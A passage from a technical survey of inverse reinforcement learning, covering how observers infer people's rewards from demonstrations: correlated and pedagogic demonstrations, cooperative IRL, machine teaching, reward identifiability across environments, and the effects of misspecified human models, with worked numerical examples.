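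They handle this by penalizing large errors. If the penalty applies to squared errors, the best shared value for the three commuters is the average, 0.67. That is reasonable if people err in different directions. But if an old sign has convinced all three that the park is closed, the average includes the false belief, and the program treats it as part of what they want.

In a grid experiment with 121 combinations of accuracy and precision, policies from this model did 30.3 percent better on average than policies from ordinary maximum entropy IRL. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the simulated teachers' errors at random around zero, which favours the model. They also trained programs on a mixture of expert computer play and human play in two Atari games. Their method scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for the method it extends. The human recordings came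 from screenshots of web browsers and differed in colour and timing from the program's version of the game, so the human data differed from the expert data in more than skill. A program can also play well with the wrong reward, so these scores don't show whether the method inferred the right one.

### A Boltzmann rule for whole policies

A person can take route A, B or C to work. Route B is the shortest and has the highest reward, but for four days she takes route A. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that the ordinary Boltzmann model, with a known reward, still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day. They propose to apply the Boltzmann rule to her choice of a policy instead:

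P(π) ∝ μ(π) · exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of the policy, and μ(π) is the weight the policy has before the reward comes into it. They call this the Boltzmann policy distribution. The person draws one policy from it and keeps that policy, and the observer predicts her next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible:

P(a_t | history) = ∫ π(a_t|s_t) · P(π | history) dπ

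The person is more likely to take route A under policies that favour it, so each of her four days on route A gives those policies more weight. By the fifth day the model predicts route A, even though the observer's view of the reward hasn't changed. Her actions are therefore dependent if only the reward is known, although they are independent given the policy.

How quickly the prediction shifts depends on μ, for which Laidlaw and Dragan draw the action probabilities in each state from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. When α is small, most policies nearly always take the same action in a given state. Suppose there are only two routes, equally good. After one day on route A, the model gives route A a probability of (1 + α)/(1 + 2α) for the next day, which is 86 percent for α = 0.2 and 67 percent for α = 1. After four days on route A, the probabilities are 95 and 83 percent. Under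 the ordinary Boltzmann rule, the probability stays at 50 percent.

These draws are independent across states, so the model connects different states only through the reward. In one of their examples, a person walks back and forth around an obstacle between an apple tree and a basket. A policy that starts to the right and then turns back collects few apples, so an observer who sees the first step to the right can predict several more steps in that direction.

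There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the state and a list of random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each list of numbers produces a different policy. Training favors policies that score well while keeping them varied. They then run 50,000 of these policies and train a second network to predict each action from the earlier ones. Neither network is trained on human data.

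They tested the model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The data came from pairs of people playing in three kitchens, and each game lasted about three minutes, or 1,200 time steps. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, although the only human behaviour it had seen was the earlier part of the same game. It also predicted better with α = 0.2 than with α = 1 in every kitchen, which fits the idea that people repeat themselves.

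Part of the gap arose because most of the recorded actions were "stay", in which a player does nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the Boltzmann model's predictions improved, though they were still worse than those of the other two models. They also used β = 10 for both the Boltzmann model and their own, because simulated players with a lower β scored almost nothing. They did not fit β to the human players, and a Boltzmann model with a fitted β might have done better.

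In a second test, which measured cooperation, Laidlaw and Dragan trained programs to play alongside each model and then paired them with a simulated partner that imitated human players. Programs trained with the policy model did consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving the programs a memory of the partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising if the policy model's advantage is that it adapts to a person's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that programs with memory are hard to train.

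### When the hidden cause absorbs the evidence

The reward in these experiments was known because the game keeps score. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that predicts people better should also lead to better inferences about their rewards, but they leave inferring rewards to future work. An observer using their model to do so would have to compute, for each candidate reward, the constant that makes the probabilities of all policies add up to 1.

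This model also limits what one person's behaviour can reveal. Suppose that always taking the street is worth 1 more in total to the commuter than always taking the park under "time", and 1 less under "greenery". With β = 1, an observer watches her for years and learns that her policy is to take the street on 73.1 percent of mornings. This policy has a density proportional to e^0.731 under "time" and e^0.269 under "greenery", with the same constant in both cases because the two rewards mirror each other. The odds for "time" are therefore e^0.462, or 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of 61 percent, and watching more mornings can't raise it. An observer who used the ordinary product would have become certain of "time" long before learning the policy this precisely.

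A higher β raises the limit, but even with β = 10 the odds would stop at about 100 to 1. Which observer is right depends on where the 73.1 percent comes from. If the commuter weighs the two routes each morning, every morning is new evidence of what she wants. If she settled into a pattern years ago, the observer has seen one decision many times. In that case, to learn more, the observer would have to watch other commuters with the same reward who each settled into their own pattern, or watch this one after she moves to another town.

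Ignoring a hidden cause can also bias the estimate itself. *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger, 2023) treats each demonstration as a noisy copy of one optimal sequence of control inputs. The demonstrations are independent given that sequence. A common method looks for the objective that comes closest to making every noisy copy optimal, without estimating the sequence.

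Suppose a person pushes a lever by an amount u. The effort costs u², and missing the target at 1 costs θ(1 − u)². The best push satisfies u = θ(1 − u), so if θ is 1 she aims for 0.5. Her actual pushes vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Even with unlimited pushes, an observer who chooses the θ that minimises the squared violations of this equation gets 0.6. An observer who first averages the pushes to estimate the one she intended gets the correct value of 1. Rickenbach and colleagues estimate the optimal sequence and the objective together. They prove that the estimate converges to the truth for linear systems with quadratic costs, provided that the optimisation finds the best solution.

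Sometimes an observer can separate the hidden cause from the reward by changing the situation. If Ann always leaves the window seat to Ben, she may dislike the window or she may care about Ben. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* models this with an altruism level λ_i for each person i in a group of n:

effective reward of i = r_i + λ_i/(n − 1) · (sum of the others' own rewards)

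Here r_i is what the person wants for herself. Watching Ann and Ben for longer doesn't separate the two explanations, but watching Ann with Carl, who has no interest in the view, may. The paper proves that if each person appears in two groups that lead to sufficiently different situations, an observer who knows everyone's policies and altruism levels can recover everyone's own reward up to a constant. It also reports that, under these conditions, not knowing the altruism levels adds no further ambiguity. In the best case, the observer needs only one extra person and three different groups.

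## 2016 to 2026: teachers who choose demonstrations in order to inform

A teacher's habits and shared mistakes across demonstrations make those demonstrations depend on one another without her intending it. A teacher who knows that someone is learning from her may also make them dependent on purpose, by choosing each one to add information the others don't provide.

Suppose an observer watches a woman cross a courtyard twice. Each time she must step on either an orange strip or a purple one. The observer assumes that she makes no mistakes, and considers it equally likely that either both strips are safe or only the orange one is. If she only wants to get across and both strips are safe, she picks one at random each time, so she steps on orange twice with probability 1/4. If only orange is safe, she steps on it both times. After two orange crossings, the probability that only orange is safe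 therefore rises from 50 to 80 percent.

If she wants to show the observer which strips are safe, she will use each strip once when both are safe, so two orange crossings make it certain that only orange is safe. If she picks at random which strip to use first, each crossing on its own is still equally likely to be orange or purple when both are safe. An observer who multiplies the probabilities of the two crossings gives "only orange" 80 percent instead of certainty. Each probability is correct, but multiplying them ignores that she chose the crossings as a pair. Multiplying therefore understates the evidence from repetition here, whereas it overstates it when she repeats a crossing out of habit.

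### Doing a task and showing it

Ho and colleagues give a similar example with numbers. Someone who draws three even numbers at random, with replacement, is as likely to get 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a teacher who wants to explain "even number" will choose the second set, because a learner who sees only twos may think the concept is "the number 2".

Ho and colleagues apply this idea to demonstrations. They start with a learner who uses ordinary Bayesian IRL and assumes that the teacher is only doing the task. After a trajectory j, this learner's posterior is P_observing(R|j). A teacher who is showing the task favours trajectories that give the true reward a high posterior:

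P_showing(j|R) = P_observing(R|j)^α / Σ_j′ P_observing(R|j′)^α

When α is 0, the teacher picks a trajectory at random, and as α grows, she increasingly favors the most informative one. This formula can't be written as a product with one factor per action, because the teacher compares whole trajectories and the learner's posterior given each trajectory has a sum of products in its denominator.

In this invented example, six squares form two rows of three. The teacher starts at the top left and wants to reach the top right. She can walk straight there in two steps or take a four-step detour through the bottom row, whose middle square is orange. A wall separates the orange square from the one above it, and she never turns back, so her only choice is at the start. Each step has a reward of −0.5. The orange square is either safe or dangerous, and the learner thinks these equally likely. If it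 is dangerous, entering it adds a further −2. Excluding the reward at the goal, the straight walk has a total reward of −1, and the detour has −2 if the orange square is safe and −4 if it is dangerous.

With β = 1 and α = 3, the teacher takes the detour this often:

| Teacher | Orange safe | Orange dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 26.9% | 4.7% |
| Showing the task | 88.2% | 1.8% |

A learner who assumes that the teacher is only doing the task gives "safe" a probability of 85.0 percent after the detour and 43.4 percent after the straight walk. If orange is safe, the teacher therefore weighs 0.850³ against 0.434³ and usually takes the detour. A learner who knows that the teacher is showing the task gives "safe" a probability of 98.0 percent after the detour but only 10.7 percent after the straight walk, because the teacher would probably have taken the detour if orange were safe.

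The formula has no separate term for what the teacher loses by taking a path. With α = 1, she would cross a dangerous orange square 21 percent of the time, which is bad for her and misleads the learner. A later version of the model corrects this by adding a bonus to the ordinary reward whenever the learner's belief in the true reward rises.

### What people do when they teach

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with 60 people each. In the first, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people approached from the side that best distinguished the goal from the others. The group showing a partner did so in 1.82 of three rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for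 the group only doing the task. The group showing a partner also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict.

The second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each color was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible rewards. People who were showing visited a greater variety of safe tiles and returned to the same squares more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group). The two groups won about the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. Teachers might make fewer detours if extra steps lost them points.

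For the people who were showing, the showing model fitted behaviour better than the ordinary Boltzmann model did. The showing model had four adjustable parameters and the Boltzmann model had one, but the Boltzmann model still fitted the other group better. Ho and colleagues also gave both groups' trajectories to an existing IRL program that assumes ordinary behaviour. The program recovered the true reward better from the trajectories of people who were showing, even though its assumption was wrong for that group.

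### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function, but both know the prior over reward functions and see each other's actions. The robot tries to increase the human's reward without adopting her tastes. For example, if she wants coffee every morning, it should learn to make her coffee rather than to want coffee itself. The robot can help her more once it knows what she wants, so she has a reason to teach it.

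In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

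When the two values add up to 1, she does best by making one of each if a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. Someone acting as if alone would do this only at 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that acting as if alone isn't always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects the human to act that way.

They also prove that the two players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state and the robot's current belief about the reward. An observer can therefore multiply the probabilities of such a teacher's actions again, provided each probability is conditioned on that belief as well as on the reward and the state. In the courtyard, the woman's second crossing depends on the first only through what the observer has learned from it, so conditioning on the reward and her position alone isn't enough.

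Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 500 reward functions on a grid, each with 3 features and again with 10. The robot used maximum entropy IRL. One simulated human went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there. The other balanced its own reward against matching the feature totals the robot would expect under the true reward, so it visited several good places. The robot that watched the second human inferred the reward more accurately and lost less reward afterwards (p < 0.0001 on all three measures).

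The informative human was a program that knew how the robot learned. It taught best when the robot expected it to be moderately reliable, because many rewards predict the same behaviour when β is very low or very high. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) objects that people may find it easier to do a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, since teaching also requires thinking about how the robot learns.

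Computing good policies for both players is also hard. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used small grids and about ten or fewer reward parameters, while its own game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let both players learn near-optimal policies in repeated assistance games.

### Which mistake about the teacher costs more?

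A learner often can't tell whether a teacher is showing a task or only doing it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a teacher literal if she is only doing the task, and pedagogic if she chooses demonstrations to inform a learner who assumes she is only doing it. They call a learner literal or pedagogic according to which kind of teacher the learner assumes.

In their example, a robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal teacher uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic teacher always uses the grass. If it may not, both use the pavement. The robot starts by assigning the two cases equal probability, then sees the teacher on the pavement. A literal learner now assigns a probability of 67 percent to the grass being forbidden, and a pedagogic learner assigns 100 percent. If the grass is allowed and the teacher is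 literal, the teacher will still use the pavement half the time, and each time a pedagogic learner will wrongly become certain that the grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan prove a ranking that holds whenever teacher and learner share the same payoff U:

U(pedagogic teacher, pedagogic learner) ≥ U(pedagogic teacher, literal learner) ≥ U(literal teacher, literal learner) ≥ U(literal teacher, pedagogic learner)

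The first inequality holds because the pedagogic learner is, by definition, the best learner for a pedagogic teacher. The second holds because a literal learner does at least as well with a pedagogic teacher as with a literal one. The third holds because the literal learner is the best one for a literal teacher. A learner that treats a pedagogic teacher as literal therefore never does worse than one that treats a literal teacher as pedagogic.

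This gives the literal learner the better worst case, but it doesn't show that the literal learner loses less by being wrong about how the person chooses demonstrations. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a task where it can lose more. A person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, one of which is an L. At one point, placing a block at the side is right for both shapes, and placing it on top is right only for the L. If a literal robot starts with a probability below 1/3 for the other shape, a side block can't raise that probability above 1/2, however reliable the robot thinks the person is, so it builds the L whatever she does. A pedagogic person who wants the L places her block on top, so a pedagogic learner can treat a side block as a request for the other shape.

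Suppose 75 percent of people want the L. The literal robot always builds it, so it is right 75 percent of the time with both literal and pedagogic people. The pedagogic robot is always right with pedagogic people. With literal people who want the L, it is wrong the half of the time that they choose the side, so it is right with 62.5 percent of literal people overall. The pedagogic robot therefore does better than the literal one if more than a third of people are pedagogic. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pedagogic robot also gives people more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate, though literal people in this example would often exercise that control by accident.

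Evidence about real people favours the literal learner. Milli and Dragan used the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment and had each learner guess which of the eight rewards was true. The pedagogic learner did worst with people who were only doing the task. It also did slightly worse than the literal learner with people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not significant.

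One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do so in the way the model predicts. The literal model better described 89.7 percent of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 percent of those teaching it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 percent followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner was still more accurate in that simulation, so people must also depart from the model in other ways.

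Milli and Dragan then gave the pedagogic learner a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's actions much better, but the learner's inferences didn't improve. They point out that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. Their numerical example works only because the learner's prior wrongly treats two rewards as equally likely, although one of them produced six of the nine observations. The general point is still right, because a model that is badly wrong about how fast people walk will predict their movements poorly but can still infer their destinations well if speed is unrelated to destination.

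### What well-chosen demonstrations can convey

Machine teaching research looks for the smallest set of examples that teaches a learner what it needs. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) start from Ng and Russell's inequalities, which describe all the rewards that make a policy optimal. Each demonstration establishes some of these inequalities. Brown and Niekum's program removes the inequalities that follow from others, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most inequalities not yet established. For the cat in the three-room flat, it is enough to show two moves, leaving the bedroom and staying in the kitchen.

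On 20 random grids, the program chose about 17 state-action pairs on average, and a learner trained on them picked a wrong action in 0.7 percent of states. An older method, designed to shrink the volume of possible rewards, stopped after about 8 pairs at its most accurate setting, and its learner picked a wrong action in 18.6 percent of states. Both methods assume that the teacher makes no mistakes. Even a perfect set of demonstrations conveys no more than the whole policy would, and many rewards fit the same policy.

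Brown and Niekum also change the learner. They object that standard methods treat demonstrations as independent draws from the teacher's policy, although a good teacher avoids showing the same thing twice. Their likelihood adds a factor for the whole set:

P(D|R) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D,R)) · Π P(a|s,R)

The gap is the difference in informativeness between the demonstrations and the best set of the same size for teaching R. When λ is 0, the method is ordinary Bayesian IRL. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, the new method learned from fewer demonstrations than the ordinary one. But Brown and Niekum's own teaching program chose those demonstrations, so the teacher behaved as the learner assumed. Like some versions of Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, the formula also leaves out a constant that generally depends on the reward.

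To choose examples well, a teacher must know what the learner already knows. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, study teachers who pick two trajectories and indicate which is better. A learner that chooses its own pairs can expect to rule out at most about half of the remaining possibilities each time, because it doesn't know the answer. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out three quarters. In simulations, a teacher who also knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, they lost part of this advantage because they repeated what the learner had already learned.

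Mirenzi and Admoni therefore let the learner show the teacher a pair reflecting something it has learned that she probably doesn't know about. In a study with 101 people who alternated with a simulated teacher, showing these pairs brought the learner's final belief closer to the true reward than sending no message or a simple summary of its belief. However, the people's own lessons reduced the learner's losses no more with these pairs than with the simple summary.

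A demonstration usually conveys more than one such comparison, because it shows that the teacher's path is at least as good as every other path from the same start. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections of a robot's path and emergency stops. In a small grid, with five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations left the fewest rewards still possible, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest.

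The order reverses because demonstrations don't show how the teacher ranks the paths she rejects. If a commuter always takes the street, she shows that she likes it at least as much as the park and the canal path, but not which of those two she prefers. A single comparison between them would settle that. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons always leave fewer possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations, provided that the demonstrations don't already imply every comparison. Their analysis assumes a teacher who makes no mistakes, whereas a Boltzmann commuter would eventually reveal her second choice by taking it more often than her third.

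## 2016 to 2026: what more demonstrations can and cannot settle

With unlimited demonstrations from a Boltzmann commuter, an observer would know the exact probability of each of her actions in every state. Many different rewards would still fit those probabilities, even if the observer's model of her is correct.

### What a known policy leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards these are. Their teacher likes some variety, so besides her ordinary reward she collects λ times the entropy of her choice at every step. Her best policy has the same form as Ziebart and colleagues' causal entropy model, with a discount factor added and λ in the place of 1/β:

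π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

V(s) is the value of the state to her. Taking the logarithm of the first equation and putting in the second gives

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

The observer knows every term on the right side of the formula except V, and Cao and colleagues prove that V could be any function of the state. Whatever number v(s) the observer picks for each state, the formula gives a reward under which the teacher follows the policy π and her values are v.

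To prove this, suppose her real values differ from the chosen ones by λ · g(s). Then exp(g(s)) is an average of terms of the form exp(γ · (average of g over the next states)). The largest g is therefore at most γ times itself, so it can't be above zero. By the same argument, the smallest g can't be below zero, so g is zero everywhere.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one per state.

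The free part subtracts γ · v(s′) from the teacher's reward when she enters state s′ and adds v(s′) one step later. Because the later amount is discounted by γ, the two cancel, and her behaviour stays the same whatever values v takes. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had studied such terms in 1999 as potential shaping. The Boltzmann rule based on Q* leaves the same freedom, since the free part adds v(s) to the Q* of every action in state s and cancels when the observer compares those actions.

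A cat lives in a flat with only a bedroom and a kitchen, and at each step it can stay put or change rooms. In both rooms, it picks the option that leads to the kitchen 90 percent of the time. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, two different rewards would produce this behaviour. The cat may like the kitchen, so that a step begun there is worth 2.44 more than one begun in the bedroom. Or it may not care which room it is in but enjoy turning towards the food bowl, which it does whenever it heads for the kitchen or stays there, and which is worth 2.20 more than not turning. Any record of the cat's behaviour in this flat is equally likely under both rewards, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however long the observer watches.

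If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the room, they can rule out the second cat's reward, which leaves only the first cat's, up to a constant added to both rooms. Cao and colleagues give the general conditions under which this works. With Ng and Russell's perfectly rational cat, far more rewards were consistent with its behaviour, because the behaviour showed which action was better but not by how much.

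### A second environment

Suppose the door between the rooms now sticks and opens on only one try in ten. The cat that likes the kitchen chooses the kitchen option 76 percent of the time, because its choice now has less effect on where it ends up. The cat that enjoys turning towards the bowl still does so 90 percent of the time. If the real cat is the one that likes the kitchen, about 57 choices with the sticking door are enough, on average, to reach odds of 99 to 1 in favour of that explanation.

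A change in patience can have the same effect. If each cat discounted with γ = 0.5 and kept its tastes, the first would choose the kitchen 77 percent of the time and the second 90 percent.

In general, an observer who watches two teachers with the same reward in different environments can write the formula for R once for each environment and set the two versions equal. This gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. If the equations force one set of deposits to be the same in every state, the reward is fixed up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments value-distinguishing.

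Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. The test stacks the matrices I − γT_a of both environments, with one row of blocks per action, and counts the independent columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this count is 2n − 1. In 100 random tasks with n = 18 states and 5 actions, the count was always 35, the number required. On a 10-by-10 grid, changing either the amount of random movement or the discount factor also made the reward identifiable up to a constant.

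Passing this test doesn't make the inference easy. If the door sticks on only one try in a hundred, the equations still have a unique solution, but the two cats' choices differ by about 0.02 percentage points. The observer would need about 20 million choices to tell the cats apart. Cao and colleagues point out that when the equations are close to having more than one solution, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

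A deadline can replace a second environment. With one step left and nothing afterwards, the cat that likes the kitchen has no reason to go there and picks at random, while the other cat still turns towards the bowl 90 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues extended a result of this kind by Kim and colleagues to tasks with chance events. Their result requires that the reward stays the same over time, the final reward is known, and the teacher's possible paths are varied enough.

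### What no environment can show

A commuter may enjoy sunny mornings more than rainy ones. She can't affect the weather, so this part of her reward never changes what she does, and demonstrations from any set of towns won't reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever part of the state evolves unaffected by the teacher or the rest of the state, no number of teachers can identify the whole reward.

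They also ask whether the missing part matters. The inferred reward is good enough for a new environment if watching a teacher there would not narrow it down further. In a simulated windy grid with 400 combinations of position and wind direction, four teachers who faced different winds were enough. The inferred reward was wrong, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a new wind pattern.

They found the same in a model of a firm that invests while its productivity changes randomly. Observing two firms gave only 552 of the 799 independent columns required, yet the inferred reward predicted behaviour in a third, much more volatile market. When the observer knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three accounting quantities, observing the two firms was enough to identify it exactly.

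### Environments that the observer chooses

An observer who can design the environments needs surprisingly few of them to infer the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study a teacher who always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. They treat adding a constant to all her rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, as a change of units, so they scale the rewards to give the worst state 0 and the best state 1. They exclude constant rewards, which fit any behaviour.

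Their method begins with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs the states and builds an environment in which one action keeps the teacher where she is and the other takes her to the partner state. Her choices show which state in each pair she prefers. A single environment tests all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second tournament finds the worst state.

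The observer then offers the teacher a gamble in each remaining state. She can stay there permanently, or accept a gamble that sends her permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If she stays, the state is worth at least 1 − α. The observer adjusts α separately for each state and halves the uncertainty about all their values with each new environment. The patient who chose between an operation and medication in Chajewska and colleagues' work faced the same kind of gamble.

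The method needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments to get every reward right to within ε in a task with d states. For 64 states and an accuracy of 0.001, it takes at most 6 + 6 + 10 = 22 environments, and for a million states it takes about 50. It requires a teacher who never makes a mistake, and an observer who sees her whole policy and can send her from any state to any other. A single wrong answer would send the search for a state's value into the wrong half of the range, and later steps would never correct it.

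Usually the observer has less control and may, for example, only be able to move the walls of a maze. Suppose an animal goes to a small treat 4 steps away instead of a large one 11 steps away. With γ = 0.9, the small treat must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, of the large one. A maze with other distances gives another limit. Amin and Singh keep the set of all rewards that fit the animal's behavior in every maze so far, and choose the next maze to shrink this set as much as possible in the worst case. They prove that choosing mazes one at a time in this way needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan.

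They tested the idea on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. An observer who saw the full policy in a single maze and picked a reward by Ng and Russell's criteria had an average error of more than 5 on at least one square, even with the best of the many mazes and penalties they tried. Amin, Jiang and Singh continued this work in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the observer can give the teacher any task and sees her full policy in it.

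Kleine Buening and colleagues use a posterior instead of a set. Their likelihood is the product over mazes described earlier. To choose the next maze, they compute how much reward a learner would expect to lose in each possible maze by using the best policy it can find under its present beliefs. They pick the maze with the largest expected loss. A maze that nobody can solve has an expected loss close to zero, because every policy does equally badly in it.

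In one test, a simulated teacher walked to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. After seeing two trajectories in each of three chosen mazes, the observer had located all three goals and most of the lava. Three rounds in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. With three random mazes, the observer also missed some goals, partly because random obstacles can make a maze unsolvable.

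A larger test used a maze with continuous positions and three simulated robots. The observer always had 50 trajectories, whether from one environment or several. A policy was trained on the inferred reward and then tested in new environments. The table gives the reward it collected there, scaled so that 100 is the teacher's level and 0 is the level of random actions.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
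|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Demonstrations from several environments helped in every robot task, though randomly chosen environments helped little in the maze. Choosing the environments cleverly helped in only two of the four tasks. In the maze, adding trajectories from the same environment did not significantly improve performance, while switching to a new environment after every five trajectories improved it steadily until about the 25th trajectory. These methods return a single reward rather than a posterior. Inferring a reward is also not always worthwhile, since copying the teacher's actions scored 130 on Swimmer.

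### Certainty about the wrong reward

So far the observer's model of the teacher has been right. If it is wrong, more data still makes the observer more certain. Let p(a) be the real probability of each action and P(a|R) the probability that the model gives it under reward R. The log-odds between two rewards are a sum with one term, log(P(a|R₁)/P(a|R₂)), for each demonstration. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches

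Σ_a p(a) · log(P(a|R₁)/P(a|R₂)) = KL(p‖R₂) − KL(p‖R₁)

where KL(p‖R) = Σ_a p(a) · log(p(a)/P(a|R)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how badly the predictions under R match the real behaviour, and it is zero only for a perfect match. The log-odds therefore grow in proportion to the number of demonstrations, in favour of the reward with the smaller divergence. Among a limited number of candidates, the posterior ends up on the one that predicts best, whether or not it is true.

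Suppose a commuter loves trees, so the park path is worth 1 more to her than the street. She wrongly believes that the park is closed and that she would have to turn back, so the park looks 3 worse than the street. With β = 1, she takes the street on 95.3 percent of mornings. The observer knows that the park is open but doesn't know what she believes. Under "time", the model predicts the street on 73.1 percent of mornings, with a divergence of 0.17. Under "greenery", it predicts 26.9 percent, with a divergence of 1.08. The log-odds for "time", the wrong hypothesis, rise by an average of 0.905 per morning. After ten mornings they reach about 9, which is odds of roughly 8,500 to 1.

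Adding hypotheses doesn't help, even if the observer allows the street to be better or worse than the park by any amount. After 1,000 mornings, the posterior gives a 95 percent probability that the street's advantage is between about 2.7 and 3.3, when it is really −1. The model now predicts her behaviour perfectly, so comparing its predictions with her choices in this town could not reveal the mistake.

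Records from a different town could show that the model is wrong. Suppose she moves to a town where she can see the open park gates from her front door, and takes the street on only 26.9 percent of mornings. An observer who fits one reward to equally long records from both towns will predict the street on 61 percent of mornings in each, which is badly wrong for both. So besides narrowing down the reward when the model is right, variety can reveal that the model is wrong.

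When two wrong rewards predict equally well, the posterior can concentrate on either by chance. Suppose a commuter likes both routes equally and takes each on half of all mornings. If an observer considers only "time" and "greenery", both of which are wrong, the log-odds between them rise or fall by 1 at random each morning. After 100 mornings, there is a 62 percent chance that the odds favour one of them by at least 400 to 1.

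The commuter's mistake about the park means the observer has the wrong choice set, since she is choosing from fewer options than the observer thinks. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed that such errors can be catastrophic. The opposite error can be harmless, because under Luce's rule the odds between the street and the park don't depend on a canal path that the observer has never heard of. An observer who leaves the canal mornings out of the record can still multiply correct probabilities for the remaining mornings.

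### A worst case and a linear bound

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give one discouraging and one encouraging answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their observer picks the single reward that makes the demonstrations most probable.

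The discouraging result concerns actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any record and any model, Hong and colleagues construct a teacher whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and under every reward, and whose most favoured actions are exactly those in the record. Yet the squared error between the inferred reward and the teacher's is more than half the largest possible.

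The construction gives the teacher a strong preference for actions in tiny intervals around the recorded ones, but only under her true reward. If she steered by 12.31 degrees, for example, she would strongly prefer angles extremely close to 12.31. The intervals are so narrow that her overall behaviour barely changes and her next demonstrations would almost always fall outside them, but the probability density at the recorded actions changes enormously. Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, because it requires a teacher whose peculiar preferences match a record that already exists.

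For the encouraging result, they describe the reward by a list of numbers θ and assume strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) · (average KL divergence between the teacher's behaviour and the model's predictions under the true θ)

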